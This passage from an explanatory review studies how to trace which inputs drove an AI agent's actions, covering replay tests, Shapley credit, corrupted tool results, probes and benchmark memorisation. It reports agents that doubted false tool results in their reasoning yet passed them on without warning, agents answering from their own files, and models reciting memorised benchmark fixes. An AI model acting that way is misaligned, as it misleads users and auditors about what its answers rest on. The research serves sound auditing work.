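The problem is common in real paperwork because it often repeats the same facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long documents with charts and tables. For about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, the document stated a required fact somewhere other than the place the benchmark's makers had marked as the source. For questions about financial reports, this was true of 14 out of 26.

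Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages and tested four models on facts that appeared more than once. When they covered only the marked place, 76 to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53% when they covered every known copy. Testing the marked place alone would have missed the answer's dependence on the fact in 41 to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so most of the drop came from the missing fact rather than the damage to the page. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose inputs that always contained a copy. Some answers also stayed correct because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

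One response is to remove inputs in groups, as in the last row of the table. The number of possible combinations soon grows too large to test them all. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, which would take 51,200 runs at 50 runs each. Grouping inputs by fact takes fewer runs. To test the price, for example, the experimenter finds every place that gives it and blanks them all out together.

Finding the copies is the hard part. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found roughly half of the pages with copies. Covering the copies it detected still produced 78% of the extra effect of covering every copy that annotators had marked, partly because the detector needed to find only the copies that the model could see. Covering every block that contained the right number or phrase removed at least as many correct answers, but it hid three times the area, much of it unrelated.

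A group test can show that the agent depended on the price. But if the contract and the order both give the price, no combination of removals can show which one the model used in the original run. Changing the price in one of them doesn't settle this either. If the agent holds the invoice when the contract price is $200 and the order price is $230, it may be reacting to the mismatch, which did not exist in the original run.

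### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, handles overdetermination differently. Start with no inputs and add them one at a time, noting how much each raises the chance of the action. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs already added and v is the probability of the action with that set. With the numbers in the table, adding the contract price first raises approval from 0.11 to 0.97, and adding it second raises approval from 0.96 to 0.97. Its Shapley value is (0.86 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.435. The order price gets (0.85 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.425. The two add up to 0.86, the effect of removing both.

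This is more sensible than giving both documents zero, but the Shapley values barely distinguish an agent that needs both documents from one that needs only one of them, a difference an auditor would want to know about. If an agent approves only when both documents state the price, approvals stay at 11 with either one alone. Each document then gets (0.00 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.43, almost the same as before. The approval rates used to calculate these values make the difference obvious.

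Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that occurs only when two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. The scores totaled 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. Testing one step at a time had given the two steps together more credit than the whole effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which every agent in a team has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work, so leave-one-out scores fall to zero. A reasonable method should credit the clones equally.

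The number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of inputs. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders, which adds statistical error to the randomness of the model. Approximations that need less computation can also mislead when facts repeat. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on inputs with repeated facts, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received as the only source, and its average rank was thirteenth instead of near the top.

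### What agents do with corrupted tool results

The largest set of contradiction tests on agents so far suggests that what an agent opens often drives its answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and corrupted the results. The agents searched the web to answer 418 factual questions, asked a second AI model (a sub-agent) to summarise 45 papers and novels, and ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. In the main condition, the false results were plausible. A search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one, a summary might describe the Transformer network as built on convolution instead of attention, and a calculation might be off by 1 to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed.

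The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent put the false content into its final answer, out of those in which a tool delivered it. The override rate is the adoption rate on a narrower set of items, those that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The means across the 14 models were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
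|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the stronger evidence that an agent used the search results. Many of the false answers in those results had once been true, so a model with out-of-date knowledge might have given them anyway. But an agent that abandons an answer it can produce on its own most likely did so because of the tool. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

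Yang and colleagues also planted invented names and impossible dates, which no model could have learned in training. The mean adoption rate for search was still 36.9%, and prior knowledge could not explain it. The rate was 12.6% when they planted answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for a question asking who the German chancellor was.

Results varied widely between models. In the code task, Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of plausible false results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%, although both solved about 93% of the problems without the tool. Four models that Yang and colleagues class as frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did somewhat better than the average on a 90-question version of the search test, with adoption rates of 49 to 59% and override rates of 33 to 40%. Each question was run once.

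The problem persisted in more demanding tasks. The mean override rate was 47.3% for three models that had to combine several facts from the web, and 91.9% for seven models that relied on a sub-agent's report about a long text. Six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

How information reaches an agent can matter as much as its content. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false calculations in different ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when they came from a tool call, 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background context, and 1.8% when the user supplied them. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the label on the information may not explain the whole gap. For search results, the route made little difference. Pasting a document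 into the prompt may therefore give a different result from letting the agent open it.

An agent can also doubt a result and still pass it on. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning text. In the code runs where they adopted a false result, one model questioned the result in its reasoning 88% of the time and the other 96%, and they mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64% of runs, respectively. Their final answers contained a warning in only 12 of 528 such runs. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and code answers that adopted a false result contained a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer. Most models also made more tool calls when the results were false, as one would expect if they had noticed a problem.

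Adopting a false value therefore shows that an agent used the tool's result, but not adopting it doesn't prove that the agent ignored the result. The agent may have compared the result with its own calculation and rejected it, or run the code again because of it. A test would count these uses only if it defined the action more widely.

Telling six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption a little, from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Accuracy barely fell when the tools returned correct results.

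Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found even stronger deference in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent sorted research papers into 40 subject categories and could call a neural network trained on the citations between papers. Its answers matched the network's 97.6 to 99.2% of the time, depending on the type of paper. Agreement alone would prove little, since two good classifiers will often agree, but the network was right on only 30 to 71% of papers, and the agent's answers with and without the tool matched only 17 to 37% of the time. The tool could also return a score that flagged doubtful predictions, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call and never looked at the score. Because the prompt told the agent to consult its tools, the experiment measures what the agent did with the result, not whether it would have chosen to call the tool.

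### Tracing an action without replaying everything

Running replays on every agent action takes too much compute, so researchers have built faster ways to rank the parts of a context by their likely influence.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, feed a finished run back to the model one step at a time and record how likely the final action becomes after each step. A step that sharply raises the likelihood may have driven the action. They then score each sentence in that step by how far the likelihood drops when they remove the sentence and how high the likelihood stays when they keep only that sentence. In one of their cases, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

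Adding steps in order gives most of the credit to whatever came first. If the contract has already made approval near certain, the purchase order can add nothing, even though it would have been enough on its own. Scoring each sentence on its own partly corrects for this, because either document alone would be enough for approval. The evidence for the method is also limited. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight runs of one model and counted a sentence as correct if all five human annotators thought it had contributed. A high score, such as the 94% their method achieved for its top-ranked sentence, therefore shows agreement with what people find plausible.

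Different parts of an action can also come from different sources. When a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation, the decision to cancel may come from company policy and the reservation number from the customer's first message. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) have the auditor ask about a specific part of the action. They wrote 1,396 such questions about recorded runs, each with one correct source step. On the questions held back for testing, their system found the correct step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that read the whole recorded run.

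The main advantage of Liu and colleagues' method is that it needs less computation. Leave-one-out needed about 41 passes through a model per question and ContextCite needed 64, whereas each of the small models in Liu and colleagues' system needed two forward passes and one backward pass. These small models stand in for the agent's own model, which the auditor may be unable to inspect. Liu and colleagues state that the method traces the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. It can suggest which step to change in a replay, but the replay is still needed to test whether that step drove the decision.

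*LMLineage* (2026) argues that when an agent misbehaves, operators today cannot tell which input sentences caused which output sentences. It calls for tools that link individual input and output sentences, run beside the agent on ordinary processors, and add no model runs to its live work. Such a tool could cover every run, which replays cannot, but its links would need testing before anyone treated them as causes.

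### Looking inside the model

An auditor who can inspect a language model's internals still needs experiments, because the model's attention weights may not show which inputs drove a decision. Attention mechanisms compute a weight for each earlier piece of text, which controls how much that piece contributes to what the model computes next. Using these weights to judge what mattered to the decision is a little like using a record of where a reader looked to judge what they understood.

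In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which inputs drove a model's prediction on a range of language tasks. The weights were often uncorrelated with another standard measure of importance, how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just the weights. They proposed four such tests, and found that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic even where they left the prediction unchanged. They argued that the earlier results had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

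Both papers can be right, because the attention weights a model learned may carry real information about how it works without showing what would have happened if an input had been different. The dispute also centred on recurrent networks, an older design. Today's models have many attention mechanisms, or heads, which do different things, and some of them copy text directly from the context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based methods identified influential context accurately for some models and very inaccurately for others, and suggests taking the heads' different roles into account. Repeated text is also a problem. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* found that attention spreads importance across duplicated passages. An auditor who wants to rely on attention weights should first check them against replays on the same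 model.

Researchers can also look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside the network. If the probe succeeds, the network's internal state contains that information. This is good evidence of uptake but much weaker evidence of use, because the rest of the network may not use the information.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first had six models attempt tasks without tools, to find out which tasks each could solve alone. They then trained probes to predict this from the model's state just before it began to respond. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, so the information was in the network, but the models' behaviour didn't reflect it. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which the models could solve unaided. The information changed behaviour only after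 the researchers fed it back in as text. When they used the probe's prediction to start the response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% with little loss of accuracy.

A model can have the right answer available and still not use it. Yang and colleagues studied corrupted tool results and found that probes on three models distinguished true calculations from false ones almost perfectly (AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000), in a task where these models often accepted both. Abbas and colleagues tested what a model could answer without the passages. One model could supply the original value from memory for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

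To test whether a model uses the information it represents, the experimenter has to change the model's internal state and watch the action. Yang and colleagues did this by adding the average difference between the "false result" and "true result" states while the model wrote its answer. The models generally adopted the tool's results less often, which suggests that their decisions are at least sensitive to that difference. But at the strongest setting, all three models also became less accurate when the tool was right.

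Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, examined such changes in models that had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. The layers where a probe best predicted an error were not reliably the layers where an intervention could correct it. Random changes of the same size had less effect than targeted ones, so the direction of the change mattered. Even so, an intervention that produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions in one model also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to wrong. A change intended to edit one piece of information can disturb much else in the network.

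## Information the agent opened but did not use

A trace showing that an agent opened a document does not prove that the document shaped what the agent did next. In the tests with corrupted tool results, it often did. But in other experiments, agents received relevant information and then gave an answer that did not depend on it, or ran a tool and never opened its main result. The reasons and the fixes differ from case to case.

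### One simulation, two files

Harnesses often save long tool results to a file, outside the context window, and give the agent a short index so that it can open the parts it wants. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects agents that operate PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. PHREEQC is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. It writes a report after each run, and some reports exceed 800,000 characters. An agent can also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, which gives the same values with more digits.

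The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, each describing a simulation and asking for one result, such as a pH. The wrong numerical options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent could not rely on an estimate. In one condition the harness pasted the report into the tool result, and in another it supplied a table of contents and the agent had to open the report itself.

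A wrong answer does not reveal where the agent went wrong. To find out, Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up and searched every tool result that the agents had received. For each run on a question with a numerical answer, they asked:

1. Did the agent compute the correct value? It did if any of its simulations printed that value.
2. If so, did the agent see it? It did if the value appeared in text that reached the model, which is access in the sense used here.
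3. If so, did the agent answer with it?

Accuracy is then

psc + u,

where p, s and c are the rates of "yes" answers to the three questions, and u is the share of answers that were correct even though the correct value never reached the model, such as lucky guesses. For GPT-5.2 the rates were:

| | Report pasted in | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the value (p) | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, if computed (s) | 96.6% | 90.7% |
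| Answered with it, if seen (c) | 95.3% | 82.4% |

The product psc falls from about 60% to 47%, and most of the drop comes from the last row. GPT-5.2 ran the right simulation nearly as often as before, but it was less likely to answer with the value it had computed and seen.

In one such run, GPT-5.1 had to choose the pH of pure water after the addition of a little sulphuric acid from four options: 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The agent ran the simulation and received a table of contents that pointed to the relevant part of the report. Line 120 of the report gave the correct answer, 2.751. But the agent opened the second file, which it had defined itself, found 2.75065 there, and answered 2.750, cutting off the last two digits instead of rounding.

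In this run, the agent did base its answer on the file it opened. But an agent that runs a simulation does not necessarily answer from the simulation's report. An earlier study of the same questions attributed the lower accuracy to the models' limited ability to navigate the report, although the models often had not opened it.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "evidence substitution" for cases where an agent leaves the tool's main output unopened and answers from a file of its own design. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 skipped the report in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. The agents' own files could mislead them when the longer number rounded to the correct option but truncated to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such cases and GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, compared with 1 of 35 for Sonnet.

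These comparisons don't show whether the agents also set up different simulations in the two conditions. To control for this, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions and stopped each one just after its first successful simulation. They then continued each run twice, once with the report pasted in and once with the table of contents. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Both continuations started from the same simulation, so the loss came from how the harness delivered the report.

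Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, which suggests that poor rounding did not cause the errors. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 cases, and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19. A different instruction named the report as the authoritative source and told the agents not to answer from their own files. The rate at which they skipped the report then fell below 2%, and all three GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the correct value. Their overall accuracy was lower, at 62 to 82%, mainly because they often set up the wrong simulation.

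Evidence substitution may not show up in final accuracy at all. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in four out of ten runs, but it was about as accurate overall with the table of contents as with the full report, partly because it computed the correct value more often.

In a few runs the agent received the report and still answered incorrectly. In 12 runs, mostly with the report pasted in, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 received both the correctly rounded value and a longer one that gives a wrong option if truncated. They answered correctly in only three of these runs, while Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33 similar runs.

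### Code that agents viewed and then left off their lists

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* could check what each agent saw against a known correct value. Programming tasks rarely depend on a single number, so *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) relies on human judgement about which code is relevant. In each of its 1,136 tasks, an agent tries to resolve a reported issue in one of 66 software projects. Experienced developers started from a known fix and marked the code someone would need to produce it. To check that this code was enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts at a fix. They accepted the marking if at least one attempt passed the project's tests, and otherwise sent the task to new annotators.

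As the agent works, the software records the file and line numbers of each piece of code it displays. Just before the agent submits its fix, the harness asks it to list the code behind the fix. If V is all the code the agent viewed, L the code on its list and G the code that the developers marked, then

drop = 1 − |L ∩ G| / |V ∩ G|.

An agent that viewed 100 marked lines and listed 80 of them would have a drop of 0.20. The drop was 0.179 for GPT-5, 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.431 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.435 for Devstral 2.

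*CONTEXTBENCH* interprets this as relevant code that agents found but did not use. The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because the agent declares L itself, which makes L closer to a citation than to a measure of use. An agent might list a function that made no difference, or leave out one that led it to look for the bug elsewhere.

The wording of the request adds to the uncertainty. In one harness, the agent has to report the code "you used to generate the patch" and then the sections "you examined to create your patch". In another, it has to list the source files it "viewed or edited". These are different questions, and a model that gives shorter answers will have a larger drop even if it works in the same way. In a third harness, OpenHands, the record of viewed code also depends on the agent, which has to state the lines it is about to display.

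The developers' markings are more reliable. When the researchers repeated the tracing for 82 tasks that had two equivalent fixes, the two sets of marked code overlapped by 95% on average. But this is evidence about which code supports a fix, and the benchmark includes no replays that could test whether the agent used that code.

In one of its case studies, an OpenHands agent had to fix a time-zone bug in the web framework Django that affected several database systems. The agent could not run one of them, MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in another, SQLite. It then fixed the MySQL code but left the SQLite code unchanged, although its own test had just shown the bug there.

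### Changing the data and running the agent again

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did run the causal test, on agents that analyse biological data. The agents answered 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, the researchers made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They confirmed every edit with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agent on each version.

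A correct answer counted as grounded in the evidence if it passed two further tests. When the evidence was missing, the agent had to change its answer or say that the data were not enough to answer the question. When the evidence was reversed, it had to switch to the newly supported answer. Three Claude models were correct 95% of the time with the original data, but only 41% of their runs met the full standard. The same models were correct 83% of the time with no data.

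In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, but the researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents stated that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

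The multiple-choice format partly explains this result, because it gave the agents no way to decline. Agents chose the original answer less than half as often when they had an added option for insufficient data. Reversing the evidence is a fairer test, because the data then support one of the options. In this test, the Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-known biology, which a scientist might reasonably see as grounds for distrusting the data. Even when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it in only 67% of runs.

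The method matters more than the exact percentages because the set of questions is small. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided from the supplied data in this way, and four of those had answers that the data did not support. Zhang and Li also prove that no way of scoring a single run can determine whether its answer is grounded in this sense. For any trace, two agents could both produce it on the original data but respond differently when the data change.

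### Repeated calls to a useless source

Even repeated calls to a source are not safe evidence that it mattered to an agent's decision, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required combining two facts. In some runs the tool failed silently, returning an unrelated paragraph for every search.

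At each step, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the run. All the agents whose judgements they collected called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they typically kept searching until they ran out of actions.

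Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness forced it to answer there, it got 114 right. It had not found those answers in the failed searches, so they must have come largely from parametric memory. Ranking sources by number of calls would put the search tool first, although it had supplied nothing useful.

Continuing to search was defensible under the basic instructions, which didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly on their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to 16 moved their answers to the sixteenth action and did not improve accuracy. It also roughly doubled their calls to the failing tool, so the number of calls reflected the action limit rather than the tool's value.

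Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, because its decisions to stop depended somewhat on how long the tool had been failing. The failures were artificial, and an irrelevant paragraph is easy to recognise. When the tool returned paragraphs that were on topic but unhelpful, the agents were less sure that the results were useless. Even so, after five results they judged useless, they answered at most 23% of questions.

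A result that contributes nothing to the answer can still affect a run, for example by leading the agent to reword its next search.

### Why agents leave information unused

An agent may fail to use something it opened because the model never registered it, because something else outweighed it, because the agent forgot it, or because it was redundant. Suppose the accounts agent opens the supply contract and then approves the invoice for reasons that do not depend on the contract price. Each explanation suggests a different test:

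| Explanation | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered | The price clause reached the model, but the model did not take it in. | Look for the price in the model's internal state just after it receives the contract. |
| Outweighed | The model registered the price, but the office manager's request counted for more. | Remove the request and run the decision again. |
| Forgotten | The model registered the price, but no longer had it or drew on it when it made the decision. | Put the clause back just before the decision. |
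| Redundant | The purchase order gave the same price, so the contract added nothing. | Blank out the price in both documents. |

Asking a copy of the agent for the contract price is a simpler but less reliable way to test whether the agent registered the price. If the contract is still in the context window, the question may lead the copy to pick out a clause that the agent had passed over, so a correct answer would show only that the model can find the price when asked.

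#### Never registered

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents overlook information. The study used AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks that agents carry out in simulated apps, and added a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The models saw this documentation in over 90% of runs but ran the command in fewer than 7%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 97.5% and 0.5%.

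To check whether the agents suspected a trap or thought that using the solution would be cheating, the researchers had another model read what each agent wrote in the three steps after the solution appeared. It found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, and few in which an agent stated that it preferred its own approach. Of the AppWorld runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the command but did not use it, the agent never mentioned the command in 78% and mentioned it without following it up in 21%. In one of the latter runs, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps and next looked up contacts in the phone app.

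This pattern resembles the radiologists' failure to report a gorilla that they had looked at, but a model that did not mention the command may still have registered it without treating it as relevant. The evidence is weaker still in the study's two programming benchmarks, where "seeing" the solution could mean only that the file name solution.sh appeared in a list.

The models could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. On one of the programming benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the solution file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when a message sent as the file first appeared asked the model to reflect on what it had just seen, and to 95% when the model was told to find and run the file. More reasoning also raised the rate, which was only 11% at the lowest reasoning setting. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the models were able to use such information but lacked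 a tendency to investigate it spontaneously.

#### Outweighed

In the biology experiments, the agents often relied on prior knowledge over the data, even though they were able to analyze the data. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in the ten questions about genes and in the accompanying data. Accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, which is near chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. Removing the names also removes other cues, so prior knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

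An agent should sometimes give little weight to information it has opened, such as an obviously misprinted price in a contract. But a trace seldom shows how the agent weighed that information against other considerations. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that scientific agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered and fail to revise their beliefs when data contradict them, which suggests that agents often give more weight to what they already believed.

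#### Forgotten

The studies here offer little direct evidence that agents fail to use information because they forget it, although compaction can remove a document from the context window in long runs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested whether agents kept searching because they had lost count of the failures. They showed three models a running count of the useless results at every step and asked them to weigh continuing against answering. The models still did not use the count to decide when to stop, so losing count cannot be the main reason they kept searching.

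Some harnesses move old tool results into storage and let the agent retrieve them. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which coding agents rarely retrieved them. It is unclear whether the agents had forgotten the results or no longer needed them.

Agents also reopen a lot of code. In *CONTEXTBENCH*, 49% to 71% of the code a model viewed at a typical step was code it had viewed before. Compaction could explain some of this, but an agent might also reopen a file to check a detail.

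#### Redundant

Redundant information is the least worrying case, because the agent would have used it if its other source had been missing. The decision is overdetermined, so deleting only one source gives a misleading result. The Claude agents were 83% accurate without the data, which shows how often parametric memory could have made the data redundant.

Multiple-choice questions create another kind of redundancy. Deleting the evidence for the correct option leaves the evidence against the others, so an agent can still reach the answer by elimination. About one in five correct runs in the biology experiments fitted this pattern, with the agent keeping its answer when the evidence for it was deleted but changing it when that evidence was reversed.

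In the PECAM1 run, the agent may have remembered that PECAM1 marks that type of cell, or it may have ruled out the other genes. Hiding the gene names makes it much harder to rely on memory. After the researchers removed the evidence for the original answer, agents still earned 79% of the credit for it with the names visible and 52% with the names hidden. Zhang and Li attribute the 52% at least partly to elimination.

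## Information the agent used but never opened

An agent can use a document's content without opening the document, because the model may have learned that content in training. This parametric memory let the Claude agents in the biology experiments answer most questions without any data. It is the main reason people who read an agent's trace can be wrong when they assume, as they often do, that the content of an unopened document played no part in the decision.

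Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because researchers usually test them on public software projects that are also common in training data.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, including Django. The agent receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The projects' own fixes have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on both the problem and the solution.

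In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the problem report and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. The models named a correct file for 60 to 76% of the problems. Some reports mention the file, but OpenAI's o3 still named a correct one about 70% of the time when the report contained no file path or import statement.

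For equally popular projects outside the benchmark, the models were right only about half the time. The gap suggests that they had learned something about the benchmark's particular problems. But half is still a lot for a model that cannot see the project, which suggests that models also know roughly how popular projects are laid out, as an experienced developer would. Either kind of knowledge can guide an agent without leaving any sign in the trace.

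In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) found a larger gap. From the report alone, two Claude models named every file that needed editing for 63 to 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 8 to 19% on similar sets. Part of this gap probably exists because most SWE-bench Verified fixes change only one file. When one correct file was enough, the figures were 71 to 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 30 to 45% on the similar sets.

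*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for more detailed memories. Human experts split each problem report into pieces and showed them to the model round by round, from broad to specific, starting with little more than the task's identifier. The model had no access to the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether it had produced correct details that they had not yet shown it.

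Every model did this for more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or described the logic of the repair, which it might have worked out from what it had seen. For more than 18% of tasks, though, the model recalled the content of the fix or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain as a good guess.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter, "edit_only", that the problem report did not call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The agent was unlikely to have found the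 parameter in the older code, because the real fix had introduced it.

This is about as close as a trace comes to exposing parametric memory. If an agent produces a specific, correct and hard-to-guess detail, an auditor with a complete log can check whether it appeared anywhere in what the model received. Such cases depend on luck, and this one arose from a flaw in the benchmark. When engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed, they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, including tests that required a function name nobody had specified. Those tests are unfair to anyone who solves the problem from the report, but they happen to be good for detecting when a model remembers the fix.

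OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one problem report and reproduced the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 could see the real fixes and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so it is unclear how common such detailed recall is. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which no model recited a complete fix, but it later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken.

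A fix that matches the original is only limited evidence that the model remembered it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can infer the same fix from the context, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. Their method, which doesn't compare fixes, tests whether a model can complete distinctive snippets from a project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the fix was already in the project's code at the model's training cutoff.

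When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that failed this check, the success rates of the top ten systems on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which they attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. A model may have seen a fix in training and still be able to work it out without remembering it.

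### Changing the names and keeping the problem

Recall tests show what a model could use, not what it does use when it has the code. The direct experiment would be to delete the memory and run the agent again. Counterfactual replay can't do this, because it changes only the text that the model receives. Chen and colleagues instead made the memory harder to apply, by changing how each project looked but not what its code did. They used four transformations:

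1. **The problem report.** One language model reworded the report, and another checked that no requirement had gone missing.
2. **Names.** Software replaced the names of the project's own files, classes and functions. "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", and "Query" would then become "Ledger" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stayed the same.
3. **Order.** Functions and classes appeared in a different order within a file.
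4. **Code.** The code around the bug did the same thing in a different way.

For the names, the harness acted as an interpreter. It translated everything the agent read, including the problem report, and translated the agent's commands back before running them. For the third and fourth transformations, which covered only code related to the known fix, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the working parts still worked and the bug was still there. They ran each task in three transformed versions and averaged the results. With all four transformations together, the results were:

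| Model | Solved, original | Solved, transformed | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Success fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks. It fell by 14.4 points for Gemini, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

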